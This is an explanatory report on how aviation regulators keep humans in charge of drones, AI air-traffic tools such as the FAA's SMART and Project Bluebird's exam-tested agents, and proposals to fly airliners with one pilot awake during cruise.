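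The dispute is about who should bear the burden of detection. Radar or cameras able to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting add cost and weight to a drone. Beacons place a modest burden on each pilot, but many of those pilots gain nothing from drone deliveries. The priority rule also makes the collision-avoidance requirement easy to meet. If drones had to give way to every aircraft, they would need to detect every aircraft, which the FAA proposes to require only in the most sensitive places, such as Category 5 areas. The pilots' case is strongest when an aircraft cannot broadcast through no fault of its pilot, for example after an equipment failure, because that pilot would also have to yield unless an exception applied.

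### The reopened comments and the missing final rule

The FAA received more than a million comments on the proposal. It refused to extend the first comment period, which closed on 6 October 2025, but reopened it in January 2026 for two weeks. More than half of the earlier comments had dealt with right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. The FAA now asked narrower questions about portable beacons: whether they were available and good enough, how they compared with ADS-B Out, how they might alert pilots, and whether users could stay anonymous. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, notes that many commenters also found it confusing that priority changed from one area to the next.

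The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Unlike the pilots' criticism, this one concerns the FAA's responsibility to plan for the working links and equipment that even a good priority rule needs on both types of aircraft.

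Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations received the rule on 10 July and still had it on 3 December. The FAA may have changed any part of the proposal, including the right-of-way provisions and the ratio of drones to coordinators. Until a final rule takes effect, American operators have to use Part 107 waivers and exemptions.

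Operators also have a newer route under Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which lets the FAA waive any regulation for certain drone flights. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), the FAA will apply the same safety test as for an exemption but drop the public-interest test. This could loosen Part 108's fixed limits for operators with strong evidence, although the FAA expects to use it mainly for cases such as tests, disaster relief and new technology.

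### Europe's calculation

European regulators start from the risk of the particular flight. Some drone operations are too risky to fly without authorisation but do not need full aircraft-style certification. For these, EASA accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) as a means of compliance, a method developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that writes guidance on drones. For example, the hospital's delivery can be assessed under SORA version 2.5, from 2024.

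The **ground risk** score depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The hospital's drone is two metres across, cruises at 20 metres a second and crosses a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, so it scores 6. Each point represents roughly ten times as much risk, so a tenfold increase in population density adds one point.

The hospital can then take off one point for a parachute that cuts the harm from a crash about tenfold and another for showing that most people along the route are indoors, leaving 4. Under Part 108, neither measure would change the drone's population category.

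**Air risk.** Flights below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace over a town start in the second-highest of four air-risk classes because helicopters may pass through. The hospital could argue for a lower class with evidence that its route has little traffic. If it doesn't, its collision-avoidance arrangements have to cut the remaining risk to about a third. These arrangements may include a remote pilot, and this is the first step in the calculation that considers the pilot's abilities. The hospital has to assess whether the display allows the pilot to decide in time, and the drone must carry out a command within three seconds.

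**Assurance.** The ground and air risk scores together place the flight at one of six levels, known as SAILs. The ground score alone would put the flight at SAIL III, but the air risk raises it to SAIL IV. The level determines how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives, several of which concern people.

| Objective | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Medium | High |
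| Procedures are sound, and the crew follows them | High | High |
| The crew is trained and current | Medium | Medium |
| The crew is fit for duty | Medium | Medium |
| The system recovers from human error | Low | Medium |
| The controls and displays suit the people using them | Low | Medium |

For the last objective, a low level of assurance requires inspecting or analysing the display, and a medium level requires demonstrations or simulations. If the hospital had shown that its airspace was quiet, it could have avoided those trials, but its pilots would still have needed the same standard of training. Part 108 would require five hours of experience whatever the risk, and a fuller training programme only for certificate holders.

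SORA also gives each level a rough limit on how often control of the operation may be lost. For SAIL IV, the limit is about once in 10,000 flight hours. By the formula used earlier for airliners, showing this by testing would take about 30,000 hours without a loss of control. A hundred drones, each flying an hour a day, could log those hours in 300 days. Loss of control covers human mistakes as well as technical faults, so flights with ordinary crews would test both together. In practice, operators rely heavily on evidence about design, procedures and training, and SORA does not require a set recovery rate for the crew. The hospital's simulations could satisfy the objective on displays even if the crews expected every failure.

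An authority in Europe could already approve a drone flight without a designated remote pilot if the operator could justify it. EU law still defines a remote pilot as someone who either flies the drone or monitors its course and remains able to intervene at any time, which sounds stricter than Part 108. But the EU drone regulation has a separate provision for autonomous operations, in which the pilot cannot intervene. For these, the operator need not designate a remote pilot for the flight if it properly allocates the pilot's responsibilities and tasks.

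## Who decides when AI advises or replaces an air traffic controller?

Air traffic services do two jobs. Flow management decides how many aircraft head for an airport or region of airspace, and when. Separation keeps individual aircraft a required distance apart. A person has far more time to correct a machine in flow management than in separation. The FAA now uses AI for flow management across the United States, while the AI systems for separation described below are still prototypes.

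### Planning the traffic and keeping aircraft apart

The FAA manages national traffic flow from its Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. According to the FAA, the center's staff can reroute flights, stop departures on the ground and space aircraft a set number of miles apart along a route. They can often act hours ahead, for example when forecasters expect a storm. A manager who doubts a recommendation has time to phone the affected facilities or wait for a newer forecast, and a poor choice usually wastes time and fuel.

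A controller who keeps aircraft apart is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and may have only minutes or seconds to act. A poor decision can cause a collision.

Flow management still affects safety because it determines how busy each controller is. Suppose that 60 aircraft an hour enter a hypothetical sector and each spends 12 minutes there, so the controller has an average of 12 aircraft at a time. If planners send another 20 an hour through the sector to avoid a storm, the average rises to 16. A controller who can safely handle 15 is then overloaded, even if nobody has given an aircraft a wrong instruction. A planning tool that misjudges capacity could therefore contribute to a loss of separation without contacting any aircraft.

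### What SMART recommends and who approves it

The FAA's tool is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). In June 2026, the agency gave a 12-year contract worth about $875 million to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already made route-planning software for airlines. The contract also covers Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that includes SMART and will replace the Command Center's ageing software.

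According to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace. It predicts conflicts between flights and recommends routes and departure times before the flights leave. These "conflicts", as the FAA calls them, are mostly scheduling and crowding problems, not two aircraft about to come too close. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots.

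Planning and control are less clearly separated in the larger system. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, also describes real-time modelling to reroute flights around severe weather. Some of those flights could already be in the air, and controllers would have to relay the new routes to their pilots.

Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, describes how a recommendation moves through the agency:

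1. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including controller staffing, and identifies flights that planners could reroute or reschedule.
2. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the Command Center.
3. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that manage the affected airspace.
4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

This arrangement has a human in the loop and would be at about Level 1B on EASA's scale, where the system advises and a person decides. But that person is a manager, and the controller who will handle the rerouted aircraft is not part of the decision chain.

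Airlines also have a say when SMART is used to plan routes, because they choose which routes to file. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was validating the tool with airlines to help them find better routes for their flight plans, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

The FAA began limited operations with SMART on 21 September 2026, using it for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to airspace managed by all 22 of its en route centres, which handle traffic between airports. It reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying saved in total. These early efficiency results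 are plausible, but they are weak evidence about safety because an average saving doesn't show whether any reroute overloaded a sector, or how many recommendations people rejected and why.

### A rule, a procedure or a promise?

Humans have authority over separation because existing rules make named, qualified controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART doesn't change those rules, and the FAA repeats in its fact sheet that controllers remain responsible.

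Human authority over SMART's own recommendations has a weaker basis. The chain of review, as the FAA describes it, is an agency procedure. The fact sheet cites no regulation or order requiring it, and there appears to be no published FAA order specific to SMART. The FAA could therefore shorten the chain, for example by dropping the local managers' approval, without the public rulemaking needed to change a regulation. It also would not need an outside regulator's permission, because it oversees its own air traffic service.

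Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also promised at the launch that it was "always going to be a human that manages the airspace", as quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. His promise has political weight, but controllers and passengers can't enforce it. It also doesn't define "manages", so a person who approves every recommendation without looking could satisfy it.

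Two more general texts apply or may apply. The FAA's *JO 1000.37C*, an internal order, requires the agency's air traffic organisation to identify, assess and treat safety risks, and makes everyone from its chief operating officer to individual controllers responsible for this. Because the order concerns risk management, it doesn't by itself settle who makes the final decision on a reroute. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, treats AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before use, have someone independent review an assessment of its effects, and train the operators.

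Whether the memorandum covers SMART depends on how the Department of Transportation classifies a planning tool. If the department classifies SMART as part of a traffic control system, it must apply the full set of safeguards. If it classifies SMART as scheduling software, it may be able to avoid them, but must record that decision in writing.

### The dispute over the rollout

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), declined to endorse or condemn the tool, saying that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, adds that the union wanted new technology to support controllers' experience,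 training and judgment. The union's statement shows that the FAA did not have its help in learning how a reroute looks from a controller's position, where an error in the capacity estimate would first become obvious. Nelson points out that the statement doesn't show that the FAA skipped testing.

In a letter published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days before, or not at all. They also worried that overworked staff would rely too readily on automated recommendations. Washington was a sensitive place to start because a collision there between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

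They also asked about human authority, including how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether controllers and traffic specialists could override one after local managers had accepted it, and whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override. An agency with such a record could check whether its reviewers ever disagree with the tool, and what happened when they did. Without one, its only evidence that people are deciding is that the organisation chart gives them that role.

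The department's reply was mostly about who has authority. Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace, according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The department added that the tool makes scheduling recommendations for experts to consider and doesn't actively manage aircraft in flight. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, went further in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, saying that "the machine never makes a decision." He argued that the AI does the computation and the air traffic manager is the judge.

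I think Duffy and Buckendorf are right that SMART doesn't separate aircraft, but this narrow point does little to address the lawmakers' concern about whether the recommendations are reliable and whether the people judging them have enough training and time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns more generally of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

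Davis reports that officials told NewsNation SMART had gone through phased operational tests, staff training and assessments before it expanded. They have published little that outsiders could use to check this. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation around Washington but expanded the tool's use on day 50. Bedford told the subcommittee that aviation companies and other users had asked to try the tool on more routes, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none.

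In a further letter on 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to audit the programme, including whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. In another on 24 November, two dozen lawmakers asked for the data behind the expansion and the backup plans in case SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

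The November letter came after a nationwide ground stop on 13 November that lasted nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA attributed the stop to a telecommunications fault and ruled out SMART, which the agency says does not feed directly into the air traffic control system. That separation helps protect against a software crash, but it gives less protection against a bad plan, because the resulting flights reach the controller as ordinary traffic.

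### Testing AI agents as trainee controllers

Keeping aircraft separated is harder to hand over to AI. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that today's tools predict flight paths and flag potential conflicts but leave the controller to resolve them. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides much of the UK's air traffic control. They asked how a machine would perform in the exams NATS sets its trainees.

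The content of NATS's five-month basic course follows UK regulation on controller training. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and instructors grade them on six competencies. The project team rebuilt the exercises in a computer model of British airspace, then held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts a machine could fairly attempt. They kept four of the competencies (safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors) and left out communication and human factors.

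The team tested two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote from expert interviews. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the best set of flight paths, adjusting each aircraft's waypoints and altitudes until the plan is safe and efficient. Neither agent resembles the learned systems that concern regulators most.

Each agent could practise on the training exercises, but the exam consisted of three unseen 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale and explained the grades in a report. A separate certified assessor then gave an overall verdict based on the reports. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The table shows which ones the assessor accepted.

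| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. Hawk improved after its developers used the assessor's comments to make it spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

The assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, but they failed the agents on safety for not ensuring separation. A trainee learns to give instructions that stay safe even if no further instruction follows. If one aircraft has to climb towards another's altitude, the controller first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other, so that it stops there if the radio fails. An agent that clears it all the way up, expecting to turn it aside in time, may keep the two apart but leaves no margin for a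 slow pilot or a change in the wind. The assessor noted six failures of this kind in Hawk's runs and one unsafe clearance.

Neither agent lost separation during the exam, but that is weak evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for airliners, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows, with 95% confidence, only that an agent loses separation no more than about twice an hour. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes by judging how the agents worked.

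That makes the instructors' judgement very important. To measure how far they agree, the team had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on one measure, where 1 is perfect, and 0.59 on a similar one. Both were clearly better than chance, but I would call them moderate. The instructors scored agents about as consistently as trainees, which suggests that unfamiliar behaviour didn't confuse them.

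The simulated aircraft also behaved much like those in the college's own simulator. On average, their positions matched to within about a quarter of a nautical mile horizontally and 40 feet vertically, which is small compared with the separation minima. Up to 8% of the aircraft in an exercise deviated by more than the team's limits, and the team checked those by hand.

### What a licensing test misses

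The exam is a performance-based standard. It specifies what a candidate must be able to do, whether the candidate uses rules, optimisation, a neural network or a human brain. The law around the exam is prescriptive, because it allows only a person to hold a controller's licence. An agent that passed the whole exam would have shown some of the skill the licence requires, but it would not gain any authority to control traffic.

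The test works for people partly because anyone able to pass it can probably also understand a flustered pilot, notice that a radar return makes no sense, and ask a colleague for help. Examiners needn't test all of these abilities, since they tend to come together in a person. A machine may have the tested skills and none of the others. This is why the parts that Project Bluebird left out matter. Its agents sent instructions through a software interface and never had to hear a pilot read one back incorrectly.

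One controller's blind spot affects only the sectors where that person works. If 50 sectors run the same software, they all have the same blind spot, and an unusual wind or an unfamiliar type of aircraft could expose it in many of them on the same afternoon. However, software doesn't get tired, and fatigue is the reason controllers' hours are limited.

An exam result, like a service record, applies only to the software version it was based on, so each revision of Hawk would have to retake the exam. A human controller's licence remains valid as they learn, subject to competence checks.

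The basic course is also only an early stage of training. Human trainees go on to harder courses and supervised work before qualifying at a particular unit. Project Bluebird has tested its agents on the basic course and plans to add more procedures. The study measured the agents working alone, so it provides no evidence of how well a controller would supervise one.

### ARGOS in Europe

Carvell and colleagues write that ARGOS has come closer than any other system to automating controllers' decisions. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, is developing it for its Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. Carvell and colleagues describe ARGOS as a prototype that was not yet in operation. It relies on heuristics, or hand-written problem-solving rules, instead of the latest AI techniques, they write.

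The design of ARGOS should make it easier to approve than a neural network, since engineers can trace its behaviour back to written requirements. But the design doesn't determine the controller's role, which Carvell and colleagues don't describe. ARGOS could propose each instruction and wait for approval, or it could send routine instructions itself while a controller watches and steps in when needed. European licensing rules require a qualified controller in both cases, but they don't specify how much time that controller must have to disagree.

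### One conflict, two arrangements

An example shows how much that time can vary. Two airliners are flying straight towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 16 nautical miles a minute, as in the earlier example. The usual rule applies, so they must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The obvious solution is for one of them to descend 1,000 feet.

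The timings are assumptions, not measurements:

- The system takes 5 seconds to work out an instruction.
- Passing an instruction to the pilot, and the pilot acting on it, takes 30 seconds.
- Descending 1,000 feet takes 60 seconds.
- Once an aircraft starts a wrong manoeuvre, the controller's screen takes 15 seconds to show it clearly.

Someone must start sending the right instruction at least 90 seconds before the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other. In the approval arrangement, the system proposes an instruction and the controller accepts or rejects it. In the override arrangement, the system sends the instruction at once and the controller can correct it. The error to guard against is telling both aircraft to descend, which would leave them on a collision course.

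| | Detected at 80 miles | Detected at 40 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Separation lost after | 281 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Deadline for sending the right instruction | 191 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Approval: time to check the proposal | 186 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Override: time left once an error shows on screen | 141 seconds | None; 9 seconds too late |

With detection at 80 miles, approval works well. A controller who is busy with another aircraft for a minute and then takes 20 seconds to check the proposal still approves it 111 seconds before the deadline. Override also leaves enough time if the controller is watching.

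The system might detect a conflict at 40 miles because an aircraft has unexpectedly levelled off at the wrong altitude. The same busy controller would approve the right answer 39 seconds too late, after it had been on the screen for 75 seconds. Under override, the system would have sent it immediately. But if the system is wrong, the controller sees the error only after the deadline. Suppose the controller takes 20 seconds to understand the error and 30 more to get one aircraft to level off. The two aircraft would then pass about 800 feet apart, with their collision-avoidance systems as the last safeguard.

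Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the system and the controller fail. Suppose the system gets one conflict in 1,000 wrong, and a controller who must approve its proposals rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones. Suppose also that at 40 miles the controller is too busy to approve in time in one conflict out of 50. Aircraft would then lose separation in about 20 conflicts per 1,000 if the system needs approval, and in one if it acts unless the controller overrides it. At 80 miles, suppose the controller always gets to the proposal in time, and a controller watching under override catches half the errors. Approval would then fail once in 10,000 conflicts and override once in 2,000.

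A prescriptive rule that a person must approve every instruction would thus make the early case safer and the late case much more dangerous. The advantage of override in the late case depends on the system's error rate. Showing that this rate is no worse than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic conflicts without a mistake, which is feasible in a simulator but far more than three half-hour runs can provide.

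A designer could also have the system display each instruction and send it after a short delay unless the controller vetoes it. With a 20-second delay, the instruction in the 40-mile case would go out at 25 seconds, 16 seconds before the deadline. A correct instruction would go out even if the controller was too busy to approve it, and a controller watching the screen would have 20 seconds to veto a wrong one.

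## What did the evidence show when one pilot was proposed in place of two?

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider airline flights on which one pilot sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone, and EASA published research on the idea in 2025. Time matters especially on such flights, because something could go wrong while the second pilot is asleep. In September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone for about forty years. Both agencies asked whether one pilot could provide an equivalent level of safety, but neither published accident figures comparing one pilot with two in the same aircraft.

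### Flying alone while a colleague sleeps

EASA commissioned the research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR. It covered single-pilot operations, in which one person would fly an airliner from departure to arrival, and extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which two pilots would be on board but one would fly alone for part of the cruise. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) summarised the findings on eMCO in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

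In the version studied, a rest period would last up to 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up, recover and hear a briefing. It could start only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no serious faults, and no weather or airspace problems were expected. A lone pilot with too much to do would end the rest period and call the other pilot back.

The manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. They argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, with new systems, procedures and training to cover what is missing. EU guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The manufacturers' proposal would extend the time one pilot flies alone to two hours or more.

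### What happened in the simulators

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested how a lone pilot copes when a quiet flight becomes difficult. Over nine test days in September 2024, crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Half flew the scenarios in the opposite order so that growing familiarity with the procedures would not favour one scenario.

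In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires when the aircraft was about 20 minutes from Lisbon. The researchers kept the messages from the cabin vague, so the lone pilot had to judge whether to call the other pilot back. In the second, two hydraulic faults led to a double hydraulic failure, which requires a pilot to work through a long list of actions. In both scenarios, the researchers set the aircraft's position and the weather to make choosing a diversion airport hard.

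The pilot in command always took the resting role. When the lone pilot pressed the call button, a researcher brought the pilot in command back to the cockpit about two minutes later. The rules then barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions during a 15-minute recovery period.

The researchers recorded video and simulator data and gave the pilots two standard questionnaires, one on workload and one on situational awareness. The second covered how demanding a situation was, how well the pilot understood it and how much attention the pilot had to spare.

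The hydraulic failure could give the lone pilot a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. The researchers concluded that one pilot can complete all the recovery steps only if the autopilot keeps working. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called for help early had a lower workload than those who waited.

One pilot working alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the options together. Almost all participants worried about having nobody to check their work.

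The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar instead of sleeping, and everyone knew the rest would end early. The experiment therefore tested separation and lone decision-making, and could not show how a sleepy pilot performs or how a lone pilot reacts to a complete surprise. The researchers made no claim about how often the hazards would occur, because they had too few crews.

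A separate study in an Airbus A320 simulator looked at sleepiness, fatigue and boredom. The lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. They were also bored, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the lone-pilot period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

In one run, the crew faced an engine fire after a rest period had ended early. They did as well as crews that had stayed together, which is encouraging. But when the fire started, the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit, having been awake for less than three minutes. The run therefore gives little evidence about how a pilot would handle an engine fire alone.

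### Sleepy pilots at both ends of the rest period

People are often groggy and think poorly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The A320 study found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, but it had few participants. Earlier research reviewed by Rutten and colleagues suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

A longer recovery period would protect against groggy decisions but leave the lone pilot without help for longer. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes and 280 in 35, so it could pass a good diversion airport before the second pilot is allowed to take part in the decision. A longer recovery also leaves less time for sleep. If the final briefing takes ten minutes, a 150-minute period leaves at most 125 minutes for sleep with a 15-minute recovery, and 105 with a 35-minute one.

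Most participants in the A350 study struggled to follow the 15-minute rule. Several called it artificial, and they found it especially unrealistic to expect a pilot in command to sit and watch an emergency. Letting pilots decide when they are ready would not solve the problem, because people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia.

Fatigue also affects the pilot who stays awake. A pilot alone at night has nobody to talk to and little to do, and can't stand up to stretch because the seatbelt must stay fastened in case of turbulence. The literature review found no good evidence on how long periods alone in a cockpit affect performance.

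### If the lone pilot collapses

Two pilots sitting together notice each other's behaviour. In a 1971 simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, one pilot feigned a subtle incapacitation, and the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues argue that an automatic detector would have to do about as well, and they found none that could.

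Cameras can track blinking and drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere with them. A system could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as vigilance devices on trains do, but it could produce false alarms and distract the pilot. A program could check for illogical inputs, but a pilot may go a long time in cruise without making any inputs at all. Pilots would probably not accept sensors that measure brain or heart activity.

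Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, it would take an average of seven and a half minutes before anyone found out, and a brief visit might miss confusion that a second pilot would notice. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

When the autopilot is flying, the risk from a delay in replacing an incapacitated pilot depends on the chance that an emergency arises in the meantime. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, a figure that aviation doctors usually express per hour. Suppose that a detector takes 90 seconds, the resting pilot needs two minutes to return and 35 to recover, and an emergency that requires immediate action arises once in 10,000 flight hours, which is an invented figure. The chance of a collapse followed by an emergency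 within those 38.5 minutes is then about one in 16 billion per hour of lone flying.

That figure is well below the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures, so a pilot's sudden collapse in cruise may be easier to manage than it sounds. Dozing is a bigger problem. If a lone pilot slept for just 1% of the time, an emergency would occur while the pilot was asleep about once in a million hours, more than 15,000 times the earlier figure. An alarm would wake most pilots, but they would then face the emergency alone and groggy.

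The calculation also assumes that the collapse and the emergency are independent, but a loss of cabin pressure can cause both. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid loss of pressure. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues weren't sure this was feasible.

Toilet breaks are a related problem. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, which is less than the longest rest period. A lone pilot who couldn't wait would count as incapacitated, and the only replacement would be a half-awake colleague.

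### What new cockpit systems could take over

Manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have new support systems, but gave few details. The researchers therefore had to make assumptions about some of the equipment and could not test how well it worked.

| Task | Possible support | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | The autopilot flies the TCAS manoeuvre | The manoeuvre may surprise a lone pilot |
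| Losing cabin pressure | The aircraft starts an emergency descent | Both pilots still need masks within seconds |
| Recovering from a system failure | The aircraft prompts each step and sends the effects to the performance calculator | The pilot still has to diagnose faults that trigger no warning |
| Talking to controllers | Text messages replace some radio calls | The pilot still has to read and answer them |
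| Briefing the returning pilot | A display summarises the rest period | The two pilots still have to agree on a plan |

Cross-checking is harder to replace. A computer can compare a calculated landing distance with the runway length, but it is much less able to warn a tired pilot that diverting for a sick passenger is a bad idea or that the pilot has overlooked a better airport. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that made up for the loss of the second pilot's checks, and a pilot who checks their own work may repeat the same error.

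Garmin's Autoland, available on some light aircraft, can choose an airport and land if the pilot stops responding. A similar system could land an airliner if its only pilot collapsed, but it would not replace a second pilot's opinion on everyday decisions.

### Why "not demonstrated" differs from "less safe"

Rutten and colleagues concluded that eMCO cannot currently be shown to provide an equivalent level of safety. They named incapacitation detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main obstacles. This conclusion about the available evidence leaves open whether a well-designed eMCO flight would have more accidents than a flight with both pilots at the controls.

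Small experiments often leave such questions open. If nine lone pilots each handled a simulated emergency perfectly, the true failure rate for lone pilots could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. One wrong choice of airport among a few crews shows that the error can happen, but not that lone pilots make it more often than pairs do.

Showing equivalence takes far more data. Suppose two-pilot crews fail a demanding exercise 5% of the time, and a regulator would accept a single-pilot arrangement that fails up to two percentage points more often. If the two arrangements had equal failure rates, researchers would need about 1,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the single-pilot arrangement is within that limit. The result would apply only to the emergencies in the exercise.

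Because the two-pilot rule already exists, it stays in place while the question is open. If the law already allowed one pilot to fly alone in cruise, the same experiments might not have justified requiring a second. Putting the burden of proof on manufacturers is a policy choice, not a measurement of risk, but it is reasonable because passengers would bear the consequences of a mistake.

The research contains evidence that parts of the job would get worse. Detecting a subtle incapacitation would probably take longer, and the lone pilot would have no independent check. Other parts might improve because eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots would be better rested. Nobody can combine these effects into a single accident rate without knowing how the new systems perform.

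### The positions of manufacturers, pilots and doctors

The manufacturers' case is strongest for uneventful cruise, where workload was comfortable and the autopilot can keep a stable aircraft safe for some time. It would be more persuasive if they let independent researchers test their detection and support systems. The economic case is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit for airlines unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours to suit eMCO, and they saw no sign of that happening. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

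Pilot unions reject replacing two pilots with one. The European Cockpit Association has campaigned against it under the slogan "One Means None", meaning that an aircraft with one pilot on duty has none if that pilot is incapacitated. Pilots have jobs at stake, so their claims need checking. The simulator work supports their concern about cross-checking. Whether their concern about incapacitation is justified depends more on how quickly a machine could respond and how long the aircraft could safely fly itself.

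The 1% rule is a rule of thumb from aviation medicine for deciding whether a pilot with a medical condition may fly. A pilot with a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year has a chance of about one in a million in any given hour. Roughly a tenth of a typical flight is take-off, landing and other critical phases, and the rule assumes that if a pilot is incapacitated during one of them, the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft one time in 100. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about one in a billion per hour that the pilot is incapacitated and the aircraft is not recovered.

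Both reductions, to a tenth and then to a hundredth of that, depend on the second pilot. Under eMCO, both pilots would be at the controls for the critical phases, so the calculation would still hold for those phases. In an airliner with one pilot for the whole flight and no automation able to take over, a pilot's collapse in any phase would cause the loss of the aircraft, so the figure would be the full one in a million, 1,000 times higher. Better medical checks could not make up the difference, since Rutten and colleagues report that routine screening cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

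### The Citation exemptions

In 1984, the FAA first let pilots fly the larger Cessna Citations alone. These Part 25 models normally need two pilots, while similar Part 23 models can fly with one.

Some commenters on Cessna's request raised safety concerns. The FAA replied that no data specifically showed that Part 23 Citations with one pilot were less safe than Part 25 Citations with two. In effect, it accepted a lack of evidence of harm, whereas EASA's researchers looked for evidence that one pilot would be as safe as two. The FAA also expected the exemption to give operators more flexibility, reduce their costs and produce data that could help it decide whether to change the general rule.

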